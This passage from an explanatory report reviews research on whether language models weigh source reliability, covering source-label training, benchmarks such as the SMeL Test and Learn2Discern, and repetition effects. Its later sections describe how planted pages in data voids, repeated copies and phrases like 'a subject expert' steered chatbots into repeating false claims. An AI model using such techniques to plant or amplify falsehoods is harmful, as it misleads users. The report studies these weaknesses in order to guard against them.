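To find out why addresses help, Gao and colleagues replaced each site's address with a random string, using the same string for every page from that site. The average score stayed at 56.7, so the model didn't need to recognise a famous name or an ending like ".org". It could still have learned how reliable the pages with each string were, much as Krasheninnikov's model did with its tags, so this test alone doesn't rule out that the model learned which sites to trust.

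Topic labels provide stronger evidence against the idea that models learn in training which sources to believe. When Gao and colleagues replaced the web addresses with short descriptions such as "technology leader biography", the average was 56.6. Reliable and unreliable sites both publish biographies of technology leaders, so the description is little help in judging whether to believe the page. The model seems to benefit mainly from knowing which documents belong together. Gao and colleagues leave open whether it also learns to favour useful groups or only organises its knowledge better.

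Later results are more mixed. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on text from FineWeb-Edu with three kinds of label: full web addresses, the corpus's scores for educational quality, and broad categories of topic and format. Only the addresses sped up training. A model trained with them needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion.

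This gain appeared only when the test prompt included five worked examples. With those examples, the average was 46.7 for models trained without addresses and 47.8 for models trained with them. When the prompt had only the question, the averages were 46.7 and 46.9. A longer prompt may give the model enough text to infer what kind of document it is in, but many users' questions are short. Adding quality scores to the addresses cancelled the benefit. Fan and colleagues also couldn't reproduce the gain from the 90% and 10% schedule, possibly because they used different data, models and tests. Their successful models had addresses on a random 90% of documents throughout training.

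A follow-up from the same group, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that quality scores can help if they are precise enough. The first experiment had rounded them to 3, 4 or 5. Scores about ten times finer sped up training as much as addresses did. More specific topic labels also helped, though somewhat less. The table compares average benchmark scores for different labels. The two columns use different tests, so scores can only be compared within a column.

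| Label before each document | Gao and colleagues | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7 | 46.7 |
| Website name | 56.7 | 47.2 |
| Full address | 56.8 | 47.7 |
| Website name as a random string | 56.7 | not tested |
| Broad topic and format | not tested | 46.7 |
| Specific topic | 56.6 | 47.3 |
| Quality score, three levels | not tested | 46.6 |
| Quality score, finer scale | not tested | 47.3 |

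The gains are all about one point or less. Gao and colleagues trained each model once, while the follow-up averaged three runs for every label that beat ordinary training. Adding finer quality scores to web addresses didn't help further by the end of training, so the two may give the model much the same information. Models trained with either label also represented document quality more clearly in their internal activity, which supports this explanation.

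Models can also learn some of this on their own. In one version, Fan and colleagues put the same five meaningless tokens before every document. The model learned to use these tokens differently for good and bad documents, and its average rose to 47.1. But in all of these experiments, "quality" means educational value as scored by a classifier, and a polished falsehood can score well on that measure, as the previous section explained.

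None of these experiments tested whether a model believes a new claim less because it came from a disreputable site. A researcher could test this by training two models on the same false claim, one with a reputable web address attached and the other with a disreputable one, and then asking both about the claim without giving an address. The number of training pages would have to be small enough that belief wasn't close to its maximum.

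Developers have started to use labels in larger training runs. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), which documents a large open model, describes putting a line before each training document that gives its type (such as code, book, paper or web page), language, domain and source. According to the paper, the line is meant to make the text easier to predict and training more efficient. This appears to be the closest a large model has come in 2026 to training with reliability labels. The line doesn't rate how often a source is right, so the model could learn that only from how well the source's claims agree with the rest of its training data.

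## Do models act on what they know about a source?

Language models can usually identify the more reliable of two sources, but this ability has surprisingly little effect on how they answer questions. The experiments in this section put a source into a model's context, as a search tool would, and measure how closely the model's answer follows it.

### Relevant pages and credible pages

Early assistants seem to have been swayed more by whether a page was on topic than by whether it was credible. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether antidepressants work better than a placebo, and used Google to collect pages on both sides. They then showed a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", told it to use only that text, and recorded its answer. A paragraph's win rate is the share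 of its pairings in which the model gave the answer that paragraph supported.

Another model edited the "yes" paragraphs to test what made a paragraph win. Some edits added scientific references or made the tone more neutral. Compared with a control edit that only added "Thanks for reading!" at the end, these changes made little difference or lowered the win rate. Edits that made a paragraph look more relevant did much better. Adding a first line that said the text was about the question was enough.

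It may have been reasonable for the models to ignore the references. A language model had just added them, and a reader who can't look up a reference has little reason to give it weight. (A later section covers whether models can tell sound evidence from evidence that only looks rigorous.) The models' response to relevance is harder to defend, because any site owner can add a line that repeats the question.

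The models in this study, which included LLaMA-2 and GPT-4, are now very old. They also never saw the pages' web addresses, so the experiment tested their response to style more than their knowledge of particular sources. But Wan and colleagues found an early sign that models may not act on their own judgements. When they asked the models to rate how convincing each paragraph was from 1 to 5, the ratings had little to do with which paragraphs swayed the models' answers.

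### Britannica against fan fiction

In *The SMeL Test* (short for Synthetic Media Literacy), Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) also gave models the addresses. GPT-4o wrote documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and natural disasters in the style of seven sources: Encyclopaedia Britannica, the *New York Times*, Wikipedia, Reddit, 4chan, a fan fiction site, and rambling conspiratorial text with no author. Models can't know about these subjects from training because they don't exist. In one pair, a Britannica-style article gives an institute for disability research an annual budget of $11 billion, while a character in a story remembers reading that it was $9.5 billion.

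The test has three tasks. In each, the context also contains irrelevant web pages, and the prompt tells the model to judge the quality of its sources and discard the less trustworthy ones.

1. The only relevant document is fan fiction, a 4chan post or the unattributed text. The model should answer "I don't know" instead of repeating what the document says.
2. A reliable and an unreliable document give slightly different answers to a factual question. The model should give the reliable one's answer.
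3. The model writes a factual summary from a reliable and an unreliable document, each with its own facts. A second model then checks whether the unreliable document influenced the summary.

The table shows how often models failed when the unreliable document was fan fiction. In the second and third tasks, the reliable document imitated Britannica. The last four models reason at length before they answer.

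| Model | Repeated the fan fiction when it was the only source | Failed to give Britannica's answer when the two conflicted | Let the fan fiction into a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| Claude 3.7, reasoning off | 99.8% | 14.0% | 79.0% |
| o3-mini | 98.3% | 4.2% | 26.2% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

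Nearly every model failed the first task almost every time. A model might reasonably take a question about an agency that appears only in a story as a question about the story. The instruction to discard "less trustworthy" sources is also hard to apply when there is nothing better to compare them with. But these reasons don't explain why o3 also repeated the unattributed conspiratorial text in all 600 trials. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with failure rates of 37% on 4chan posts and 47% on the unattributed text.

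The second task shows that models do detect differences between sources. Reasoning helped a lot, and size seemed to matter much less. Google's Gemma 3 was about as good with 4 billion parameters as with 27 billion on most pairs of sources, and o3-mini easily beat GPT-4o, which is probably much larger. The order of the documents also affected some models' accuracy. When a Wikipedia-style article came before a Reddit post, GPT-4o was about 22 percentage points less accurate than in the reverse order, while Llama 3.3 was about 19 points more accurate.

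Reasoning helped much less with writing summaries. Ahdritz and Kleiman say the reasoning models still did better, which is true of Gemini 2.5 Pro and, by a little, o3-mini. But 49% of o3's summaries included fan fiction, compared with 30% of GPT-4o's. A model writing a summary has many chances to include a stray detail, and nothing in the reliable document contradicts it.

Invented documents may exaggerate the difference in style between good and bad sources, so Ahdritz and Kleiman repeated the second task with 413 pairs of real news stories, one from Reuters and one from an outlet that fact-checkers had marked as unreliable. They made the stories in each pair contradict each other on a trivial detail, such as the colour of a politician's shirt. Error rates rose to 43% for Llama 3.3, 29% for GPT-4o and 24% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These errors include refusals to choose, and Gemini answered "I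 don't know" 22% of the time. That would account for nearly all of its errors, so it rarely followed the worse source.

### Knowing which source is better

All the models in the SMeL Test could correctly identify the better sources when Ahdritz and Kleiman asked them about this separately. The failures therefore come from not using that knowledge, as Gemini's explanations show. Gemini declined to say whether Colin Powell's shirt was yellow or pink, even though it wrote that the Reuters document was more trustworthy than the other one, which would have settled the question.

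In one of the summaries, Gemini failed to apply its own warning about a source. It had a Wikipedia-style article about an agency, along with a piece of fan fiction that mentioned a "Climate Resilience Grant Program". Early in its reasoning, it wrote that the fan fiction was creative writing and should be used only if another source supported it, which none did. It then wrote in its first draft that the agency might run grants for local projects, and in the final summary it gave the programme's name. Ahdritz and Kleiman often found this pattern and suggest that better handling of long contexts might help.

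Other experiments have found similar gaps. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that the preferences models state when asked differ significantly from the ones they show when two documents conflict. (The next section returns to how models rank types of source, and to what repetition does to those rankings.)

### Measuring how far an answer moves

The SMeL Test uses sources of very different quality, but a search engine often returns sources that are harder to tell apart. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested finer differences with the Learn2Discern benchmark. It has 4,248 questions with numeric answers, drawn from trivia, common-sense tests, American opinion surveys, World Bank statistics and real search queries. Its 132 real news outlets are split evenly between high and low reliability scores, which combine ratings from several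 organisations. Each half has equal numbers of popular, moderately popular and obscure outlets.

In each trial, the model first answers a question. Ashkinaze and colleagues then tell it that a named outlet gave a certain answer and ask what it thinks now, requesting only a number. The outlet's supposed answer is the true value multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. The researchers assign these answers independently of the outlets' reliability so that they can measure the effect of each separately.

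Call the model's first answer P₁, its second answer P₂, the truth T and the outlet's claim C. The size of the change is

Δ = |P₁ − P₂|

and the improvement that the claim offers is

I = |P₁ − T| − |C − T|

The quantity I is positive if the claim is closer to the truth than the model's first answer was. Source discernment is the rank correlation between Δ, the amount the model changes its answer, and the outlet's reliability. It is high when the model changes its answers more for more reliable outlets. Truth discernment is the rank correlation between Δ and I, so it is high when the model changes its answers more for claims that would bring them closer to the truth. Both measures run from −1 to 1.

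For example, suppose a model estimates that Africa has 50 countries (the benchmark's answer is 54) and receives claims from four outlets, each in a separate conversation.

| Outlet's reliability | Claim C | New answer P₂ | Change Δ | Improvement I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 27 | 45 | 5 | 4 − 27 = −23 |
| 0.8 | 54 | 54 | 4 | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| 0.4 | 108 | 60 | 10 | 4 − 54 = −50 |
| 0.2 | 18 | 50 | 0 | 4 − 36 = −32 |

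The rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of rows and d is the difference between a row's two ranks when each column is ranked from smallest to largest. For reliability and Δ, the squared differences add up to 6, so source discernment is 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. For I and Δ, they add up to 14, so truth discernment is 1 − 84/60 = −0.4. This model tends to move more for reliable outlets, but its biggest move was towards a claim that was twice the true value.

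Ashkinaze and colleagues ran nearly 670,000 trials with 13 models. Overall, the size of the change had a correlation of 0.03 with the outlet's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity, so the models hardly responded to either, though about twice as strongly to popularity. No model's source discernment was above 0.06. Truth discernment varied much more, from −0.25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.22 for GPT-5.

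Newer models were better at recognising helpful claims but not reliable outlets. In people, Sperber and colleagues call these abilities vigilance about content and vigilance about sources. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, truth discernment rose from 0.08 to 0.22, while source discernment fell from 0.06 to 0.03. GPT-5 also kept 92% of its correct first answers when an outlet contradicted them, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5. Larger models showed a similar pattern, except that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had slightly higher source discernment than their smaller versions.

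Across 65 combinations of a model and a set of questions, models made better use of outside claims where their first answers were more accurate (a correlation of 0.58). This may be because knowing more facts makes it easier to spot a wrong number. Models therefore tend to benefit least from a search on the subjects they know least about, where they need it most. Unfamiliar technical fields are likely to be among these subjects.

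### How much the low scores mean

The correlation of 0.03 probably understates the effect of reliability somewhat, because it appears to pool questions with very different scales. A change of 1,000 is tiny for a country's national income but huge for the number of countries in Africa, and this variation would hide a real effect. A second measure avoids the problem by comparing trials with the same question and the same claim, whether true or false. This measure is the probability that the model's answer moved further for the more reliable outlet, counting ties as half, and it was 0.51 or 0.52 for every model.

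Ties pull the score of 0.52 towards 0.5, and there were probably many ties, because models left their answers unchanged in almost half of all trials. But even if half the pairs were ties, the reliable outlet would have won only 54% of the rest, so the effect of reliability is small whether or not ties are counted.

Truth discernment is harder to interpret, because a model that treats all claims alike doesn't always score zero. Suppose a model's first answer is right and it moves a tenth of the way towards every claim. It then moves further for claims that are further from the truth, so its truth discernment on such questions is −1. Part of the improvement in newer models may come from knowing more answers and sticking to them. The measure also depends on the truth, which the model can't see, so a good score is weak evidence of sound reasoning.

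It is also unclear what source discernment score would be ideal. A model would score 1 only if reliability alone determined how far it changed its answer, however absurd the claim. But a sensible reader should barely change their mind if a respected newspaper reports that Africa has 162 countries. Still, users do seem to want some sensitivity to sources. In a survey of American chatbot users, 96% of the 144 who saw the final wording agreed that a chatbot should change its answer more for a more reliable source.

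### Misjudging a source and failing to use the judgement

A model could score badly because it is wrong about which outlets are reliable, or because it is right but doesn't use that knowledge. To separate these explanations, Ashkinaze and colleagues asked models to rate each outlet's reliability from 0 to 1 before giving their second answer.

The models' ratings were moderately accurate, correlating at 0.41 with the outlets' real scores. Their changes of answer correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings. So models are partly wrong about outlets, and they also make only partial use of the ratings they have just written down. The correlation of 0.46 is much higher than 0.03, but it comes from models that were explicitly told to change their answers more for outlets they rated highly.

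If models' ratings of an outlet were fixed, and reliability affected their answers only through those ratings, the correlation between reliability and the size of the change should have been roughly 0.41 × 0.46, or 0.19, but it was 0.089. This may be because the models saw the claim before they rated the outlet, and rated the same outlet lower when its claim looked wrong. Collins and colleagues found that people do this. Some of the 0.46 would then reflect the models' view of the claim, and they would be using what they already knew about the outlet less than it appears. Asking for the rating first, in a separate conversation, would test this.

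### Which instructions help

The most useful prompt for judging sources told the model to rate the outlet's reliability, then change its answer significantly if the outlet was highly reliable and minimally if it was unreliable. Source discernment nearly tripled, from about 0.03 to 0.089, but was still close to zero.

Ashkinaze and colleagues tried three other prompts. The first described the task as Bayesian updating, with the outlet's reliability as the strength of the evidence. It also improved source discernment, but the models changed their answers too much, gave up more of their correct ones, and had lower truth discernment. With the second, the model had to decide whether its first answer was correct before answering again, which helped it keep correct answers. The third was an instruction to think step by step, which improved two of the measures related to truth.

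General reasoning helped with truth, while source discernment improved when the prompt mentioned reliability. A model that reasons about the number of countries in Africa will naturally recall facts about Africa, but it may never evaluate the outlet's reliability unless something prompts it to. This would also fit the SMeL Test, where every prompt told the models to evaluate their sources and the ones that reasoned did much better at resolving contradictions.

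Results from other benchmarks suggest that developers shouldn't expect much from a single instruction. *ConflictScore* (2026) describes a small experiment in which an open model, gpt-oss-20b, assessed the trustworthiness of its retrieved documents before rewriting its answers to TruthfulQA. Its score rose from 85.03 to 85.19. In the SMeL Test, most models still repeated fan fiction when warned to discard untrustworthy sources. But asking for a rating takes only a few extra words, and Ashkinaze and colleagues recommend including instructions like theirs in systems that search the web.

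### Is it only hearsay?

In Learn2Discern, the model has only a user's word that an outlet said something, and doesn't see the outlet's page. If the model treats the user's report as possibly mistaken or made up, the outlet's reliability should matter less, for the same reason that IBM's name on Saini's page is weak evidence about IBM.

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini on 2,000 trials each. In one version, they told the model it had searched the web and verified that the outlet gave this answer. In another, they presented the outlet's name and answer as a search result. GPT-4.1 Mini's source discernment was 0.029 with the original wording, 0.037 with the verified claim and 0.034 with the search result. For GPT-5 Mini, the figures were 0.023, 0.014 and 0.002. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the margins of error were about 0.04,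 so the new wordings can't have made a large difference.

This mostly answers the objection for these two models. But a search result with one line of text contains much less than a real page, which has a layout, an author, a date and an argument. A model might learn more from these than from the source's name.

### News outlets and technical claims

A newspaper's reliability may be a poor guide to whether it is right about a technical figure. The ratings behind Learn2Discern reflect how outlets report the news, and a partisan website can copy a World Bank statistic as accurately as anyone. Ashkinaze and colleagues assigned claims to outlets independently of reliability, so their experiment also can't show that following the more reliable outlets would have made the answers more accurate. They chose news outlets because these cover many topics, and they acknowledge that credibility depends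 on the claim. Drugs.com, for instance, is a better source on drugs than on films.

There is evidence that models know which journals suit which subjects and can act on that knowledge. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, showed twelve models pairs of articles with the same content but different source labels, and asked them to choose the better one. When the papers were on health, models chose the one labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time. When the papers were on computer vision, they chose that label only 19% of the time.

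Large differences between the tasks may explain why models show strong preferences between labels but only tiny correlations in Learn2Discern. When two texts have the same content, a model can choose only by the label, and the question about quality draws attention to it. In Learn2Discern, the model gives a number, which it can do without considering the outlet.

Models can also strongly prefer some sources for bad reasons. Khan and colleagues gave models three real articles on each of 3,855 news events, from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Swapping the outlets' names between the articles noticeably changed which ones the models picked, and telling the models not to favour any source did little to prevent this. The models also used credentials inconsistently. Some preferred outlets with fewer followers, and many treated the year an outlet was "established in" differently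 from the equivalent age. As in the SMeL Test, the rankings that models gave when asked directly often differed from the ones their choices implied.

Models can also match a source to a topic too crudely. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, had six models rate the credibility of meaningless statements attributed to either a physicist or a spiritual leader. Models generally found New Age statements more credible from the spiritual leader, whereas people in an earlier study had favored the physicist. When Guan replaced the New Age terms with words like "entropy" and "decoherence", most models found the physicist more credible, though the statements were still meaningless. Models might similarly overrate claims from a vendor with the right job title and vocabulary.

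None of these experiments includes a case quite like the claim that bugs found late cost fifteen times as much to fix, where a model has to choose between a software vendor and a study of 171 projects. The journal results suggest that models could rank those two sources correctly, but the Learn2Discern results suggest that the ranking might not affect the ratio they give a user.

### Newer models

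Developers have since replaced every model tested in Learn2Discern and the SMeL Test with a more capable one, and neither benchmark has published results for 2026 models. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (Ravikiran and Vohra, 2026) provides the closest evidence, with tests of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and the slightly older Qwen3-32B. Ravikiran and Vohra asked 5,000 multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages, then asked each question again with a sentence that credited a wrong answer to some source. They counted how often the model switched from a correct answer to that wrong one.

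| Model | "A subject expert" | Source right 20% of the time | Right 50% | Right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0% | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0% | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.0% | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Switching to a source's answer isn't always a mistake. If a model gives its own answer to a ten-option question a 50% chance and splits the rest equally among the other nine, its answer is nine times as likely as any other. A source that is right 90% of the time, and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, is 81 times as likely to name a different option when that option is correct as when the model's answer is. The option it names is then nine times as likely as the model's answer. If the source is right half the time, the likelihood ratio is 9 and the two answers are equally likely. If it is right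 20% of the time, the ratio is 2.25 and the model should keep its answer.

By this standard, Gemma responded to the numbers in roughly the right way, and Claude did so more cautiously. GPT-5.4 and Qwen hardly responded at all. GPT-5.4 might still have been right to keep its answers, because a model that is 99% sure should do so even against the 90% source, but Ravikiran and Vohra didn't measure confidence. High confidence wouldn't justify the behavior of Qwen, which gave up about as many correct answers to the worst source as to the best.

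The large effect of "a subject expert" is more worrying for web search, since anybody can type those words. The models gave up 41.1% of their correct answers when the sentence attributed the wrong option to an expert, and 12.5% when it said that most people had chosen that option. But Ravikiran and Vohra switched off extended reasoning where they could, and reasoning made a big difference in the SMeL Test. Three of the four models were also harder to mislead in English than in most of the other languages. Across the four kinds of source with no stated accuracy, Claude gave up 3.8% of its correct answers in English and over 20% in Bengali, Tamil and Telugu.

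Reasoning doesn't guarantee that a small model will respond to a source's stated accuracy. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) tested three open reasoning models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions with an added hint that a professor, a friend or the user's dog thought a certain option was right. The professor had the most influence on average, but the dog had about as much as the friend.

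Over most of the range, a hint multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by about the same amount on average, whether the model had initially given that answer a high or low probability. This is roughly how evidence with a fixed likelihood ratio should work under Bayes' theorem. But the ratio didn't match the source's reliability. On questions with four options, a source that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, so its hint should not change the odds. A hint from a source that is always wrong should make the suggested answer less likely. In both cases, the two models that Guo and colleagues tested moved towards the suggested answer. Warnings not to trust a source weakened this effect but did not remove it.

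Larger models do much better when they can see a source's record directly. In another of Guan's experiments, six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read a 20-week log of two villagers' forecasts of whether a river would rise. One villager had been right 18 times and the other 10. The models then gave the better forecaster's new predictions 15.5 to 41.1 points more credence on a 100-point scale. The difference between 90% and 50% accuracy justifies a gap of about 40 points, so the best of these models was close to ideal. The models also chose to consult the better forecaster in at least 96% of trials.

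These models had evidence of a source's reliability on the page, so they did not have to remember it. That may be why they did much better than the models in Learn2Discern, although a forecasting record is also far more relevant to a new forecast than a newspaper's reputation is to a trivia question. A search tool could try to supply such records with its results. But as Goldman pointed out, track records are hard to find, and nobody keeps a log of how often a software vendor's statistics are right.

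## What happens when a weak claim is repeated or planted on the web?

When a weak source's claim is repeated, a language model can favour it over a contradictory claim from a source it would otherwise prefer. Where hardly anyone has written about a subject, a single planted page can determine a chatbot's answer. Chatbots are now fairly good at rejecting falsehoods that journalists and fact-checkers have rebutted, but few unsupported technical claims have had that much attention.

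### Repetition and the ranking of sources

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert tested the effect of repetition. They gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings, products and other subjects. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose which version was right. Both versions were equally plausible, and the models couldn't rely on what they already knew because the subjects were fictional. Using tables also kept writing style from influencing the choice. The models saw each of the 7,440 pairs in both orders.

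The sources were fictional too. They were government agencies, newspapers, named individuals and social media users with handles like @GrantedMortal7505. If the two versions of a detail are A and B, the source preference for a pair is

SP = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

where P is the probability the model gives to answer A. Suppose a model gives A 55% when neither table has a source. If that rises to 65% when A comes from a government registry and B from a social media user, SP is +10 points. Subtracting the first figure removes any liking the model had for A itself. The researchers then averaged SP over all the pairs.

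All 13 models that Schuster and colleagues tested preferred a table with a source to one labelled "No source available". Across the models, government agencies ranked highest, followed by newspapers, with individuals and social media users at the bottom. Eleven models ranked both agencies and newspapers above both individuals and social media users. All the models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference. When asked directly which source was more credible, the models expressed the same preference more strongly in 139 of 195 comparisons, but reversed it in 38.

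This ranking is a sensible default for facts such as a date of birth, but the preferences behind it can be weak. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, favoured government agencies over social media users by only 3.4 points.

The researchers then repeated the less credible answer in three ways, to separate the effect of seeing the same text again from the effect of having more sources. In each case, a single table from a government agency gave the other answer.

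| What the model saw from social media | Average change in source preference |
|---|---|
| The same table twice, from two different users | 33.9 points |
| The same table twice, from one user | 30.0 points |
| One table with two users' names above it | 6.2 points |

All 13 models switched to the social media answer whenever the table appeared twice, but they still preferred the government's answer when two users shared one table.

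When a user posts the same table twice, the second copy adds no evidence, so by the arithmetic of dependent copies in the first section, it should have had no effect. A second user might provide real corroboration, but adding one without repeating the table had only about a fifth as much effect as repeating the table. The models were therefore responding mostly to repeated text, much as people do in the illusory truth effect. Most models even preferred a repeated table with no source to a sourced table that appeared only once.

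These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and they had to answer without reasoning first. In the SMeL Test, reasoning helped models choose between conflicting sources, so repetition may have less influence on current assistants. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment on them.

### Training a model to ignore repeats

Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and added that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". These instructions weakened the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

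They had more success with fine-tuning, which they tried on Gemma 3 4B. They kept one copy of the model unchanged and trained another to imitate it. The training penalty was

0.2 × D(original on plain pair, trained on plain pair) + 0.8 × D(original on plain pair, trained on repeated pair)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The first term keeps the trained copy's answers to ordinary pairs close to the original's. The second term trains the copy to answer as if it had seen each table only once. For example, if the original gives A 60% on a plain pair, the trained copy should still give A 60% when B's table appears twice.

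The training data covered only 12 fictional subjects and used only newspapers and individuals as sources. The tests covered 361 other subjects and used government agencies and social media users as sources. The trained model was also given a prompt telling it to consider credibility, so the improvement can't be attributed to fine-tuning alone.

| Gemma 3 4B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for government over no source | 29.6 | 21.5 |
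| Change caused by repetition | 45.9 | 9.55 |
| Preference for government over social media | 3.4 | 9.1 |
| Change caused by repetition | 33.2 | 7.2 |

In the comparison with no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2% and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference. In the comparison with social media, before training, repetition turned a 3.4-point preference for the government into a preference of about 30 points against it. After training, repetition reduced a 9.1-point preference for the government to about 2 points.

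The method probably needs much more work before it would help with claims about the cost of late bugs. All the repeats in this experiment were exact, and Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting the duplicates would also have worked. Blogs that copy a figure usually put it in new words. A model also needs to tell copying from independent agreement. If five research groups each measured the same ratio, their agreement would be strong evidence, but a model that had learned to ignore repeats might discount it.

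### Planting a claim where nobody else has written

Copies matter less if a search finds only one page. Aslett and colleagues blamed data voids for bad search results, and anyone can create such a void by inventing something and publishing the only page about it.

In early 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, planted a false claim on his personal website. In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he explains that his article, "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", ranked him first based on a contest in South Dakota that never happened. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were repeating his ranking to people who asked. He also invented traffic police famous for hula-hooping. When his interviewer searched for them during the recording, Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, described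 a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland who directed traffic with hoops.

A careful reader could have grown suspicious because there was so little else about the contest to find. Suppose that after reading Germain's page, she thinks there is a 50% chance that the contest took place. If it did, the probability that somebody else wrote about it might be 0.9. If he made it up, that probability is perhaps 0.05. Finding no other page then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 / 0.95, or about 0.11, so her belief should fall from 50% to about 10%. The chatbots apparently made no such adjustment.

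A second hoax on the same subject failed. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article that ranked her above Germain, but an AI tool still named him as the champion. Germain suspects this happened because several pages now mentioned his claim, including his own BBC report, which said it was false. Gizmodo later found that Google's summary no longer named any prominent technology journalists who competed at eating hot dogs, and that ChatGPT had apparently dropped the claim too. The companies may have corrected these answers by hand, so the change is weak evidence that the systems had learned to weigh such pages better.

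Businesses have an obvious reason to do the same. Germain cites a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind. About 44% of the time, it drew on a list that a company had published ranking itself first. He also found AI answers about a medical product that relied on a fake study the product's maker had put online. In Scientific American, he points out that people who visit a company's website can see that it might be biased, but an AI answer often hides who made the claim.

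### An eye disease that doesn't exist

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team planted an invented medical term. In early 2024, they published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed) about "bixonimania", a supposed condition in which looking at screens caused sore eyes and discoloured eyelids.

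By April, Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, but others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light, so people who had never heard of the disease could learn of it this way.

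Anyone who read the papers would have known they were fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper stated that all of it was made up. Some scientists still cited them in their own work. Osmanovic Thunström said she hadn't expected the preprints to carry so much weight.

It is hard to tell why the chatbots missed the jokes. A search tool may have passed them only an extract, or they may have read the whole paper and given more weight to its academic form than to the jokes. The chatbots of April 2024 were also much weaker than current ones. A modern model that read one of these papers in full would very likely notice that it was a hoax, but a competent fraudster would leave out obvious clues such as the mention of the Starship Enterprise.

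### Many sites, one story

Propagandists can combine planting with repetition. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes the Pravda network, about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that publish tens of thousands of articles a week, mostly copied from Russian state media and similar sources. In January 2025, Russian state media reported that a Danish pilot called Jepp Hansen had died in a missile strike while training Ukrainian forces. Denmark's military denied having an instructor of that name. Almost nothing else online mentioned such a person, and several chatbots repeated the story as fact.

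Sadeghi works for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. In March 2025, its staff tested ten chatbots on claims spread by the network and found that they repeated them a third of the time. By May, some chatbots had stopped citing the network's sites but still repeated Russian falsehoods that they had found on other sites. A blocklist is therefore of limited use against a story that has already spread. (NewsGuard sells AI companies a product for filtering such claims, which gives it an interest in the problem looking serious.)

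*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) disputes this account. In April 2025, the researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating each one several times and from two countries. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 linked to a Pravda site. Nearly all the links appeared in answers to very specific questions that closely matched the network's own stories. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions, not publishing them all, and counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. They conclude that the chatbots cited these sites because better pages were missing, and find little evidence that Russia had "groomed" the models by flooding the web.

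Both explanations, grooming and data voids, could be right. The researchers reason that if grooming had worked, answers to all kinds of questions should have linked to the network. But a propagandist would do best to plant stories on topics nobody else has written about, and the result would look like a data void. Their findings are better evidence of how much this matters to ordinary users, who rarely ask such specific questions, than of which explanation is right.

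Access to the web seems to have made the problem worse at first. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated false claims in NewsGuard's tests twice as often in August 2025 as a year earlier. Over that year, developers had connected the chatbots to the web and made them decline fewer questions. The second change may explain part of the increase, because a chatbot can't repeat a false claim when it declines to answer.

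### Chatbots against search engines

More recent results are better. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard on 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each story, a neutral one and one that assumed the story was true, such as "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" (Russia had shelled it). In July 2026, they put all 30 questions to six popular chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and to four search engines.

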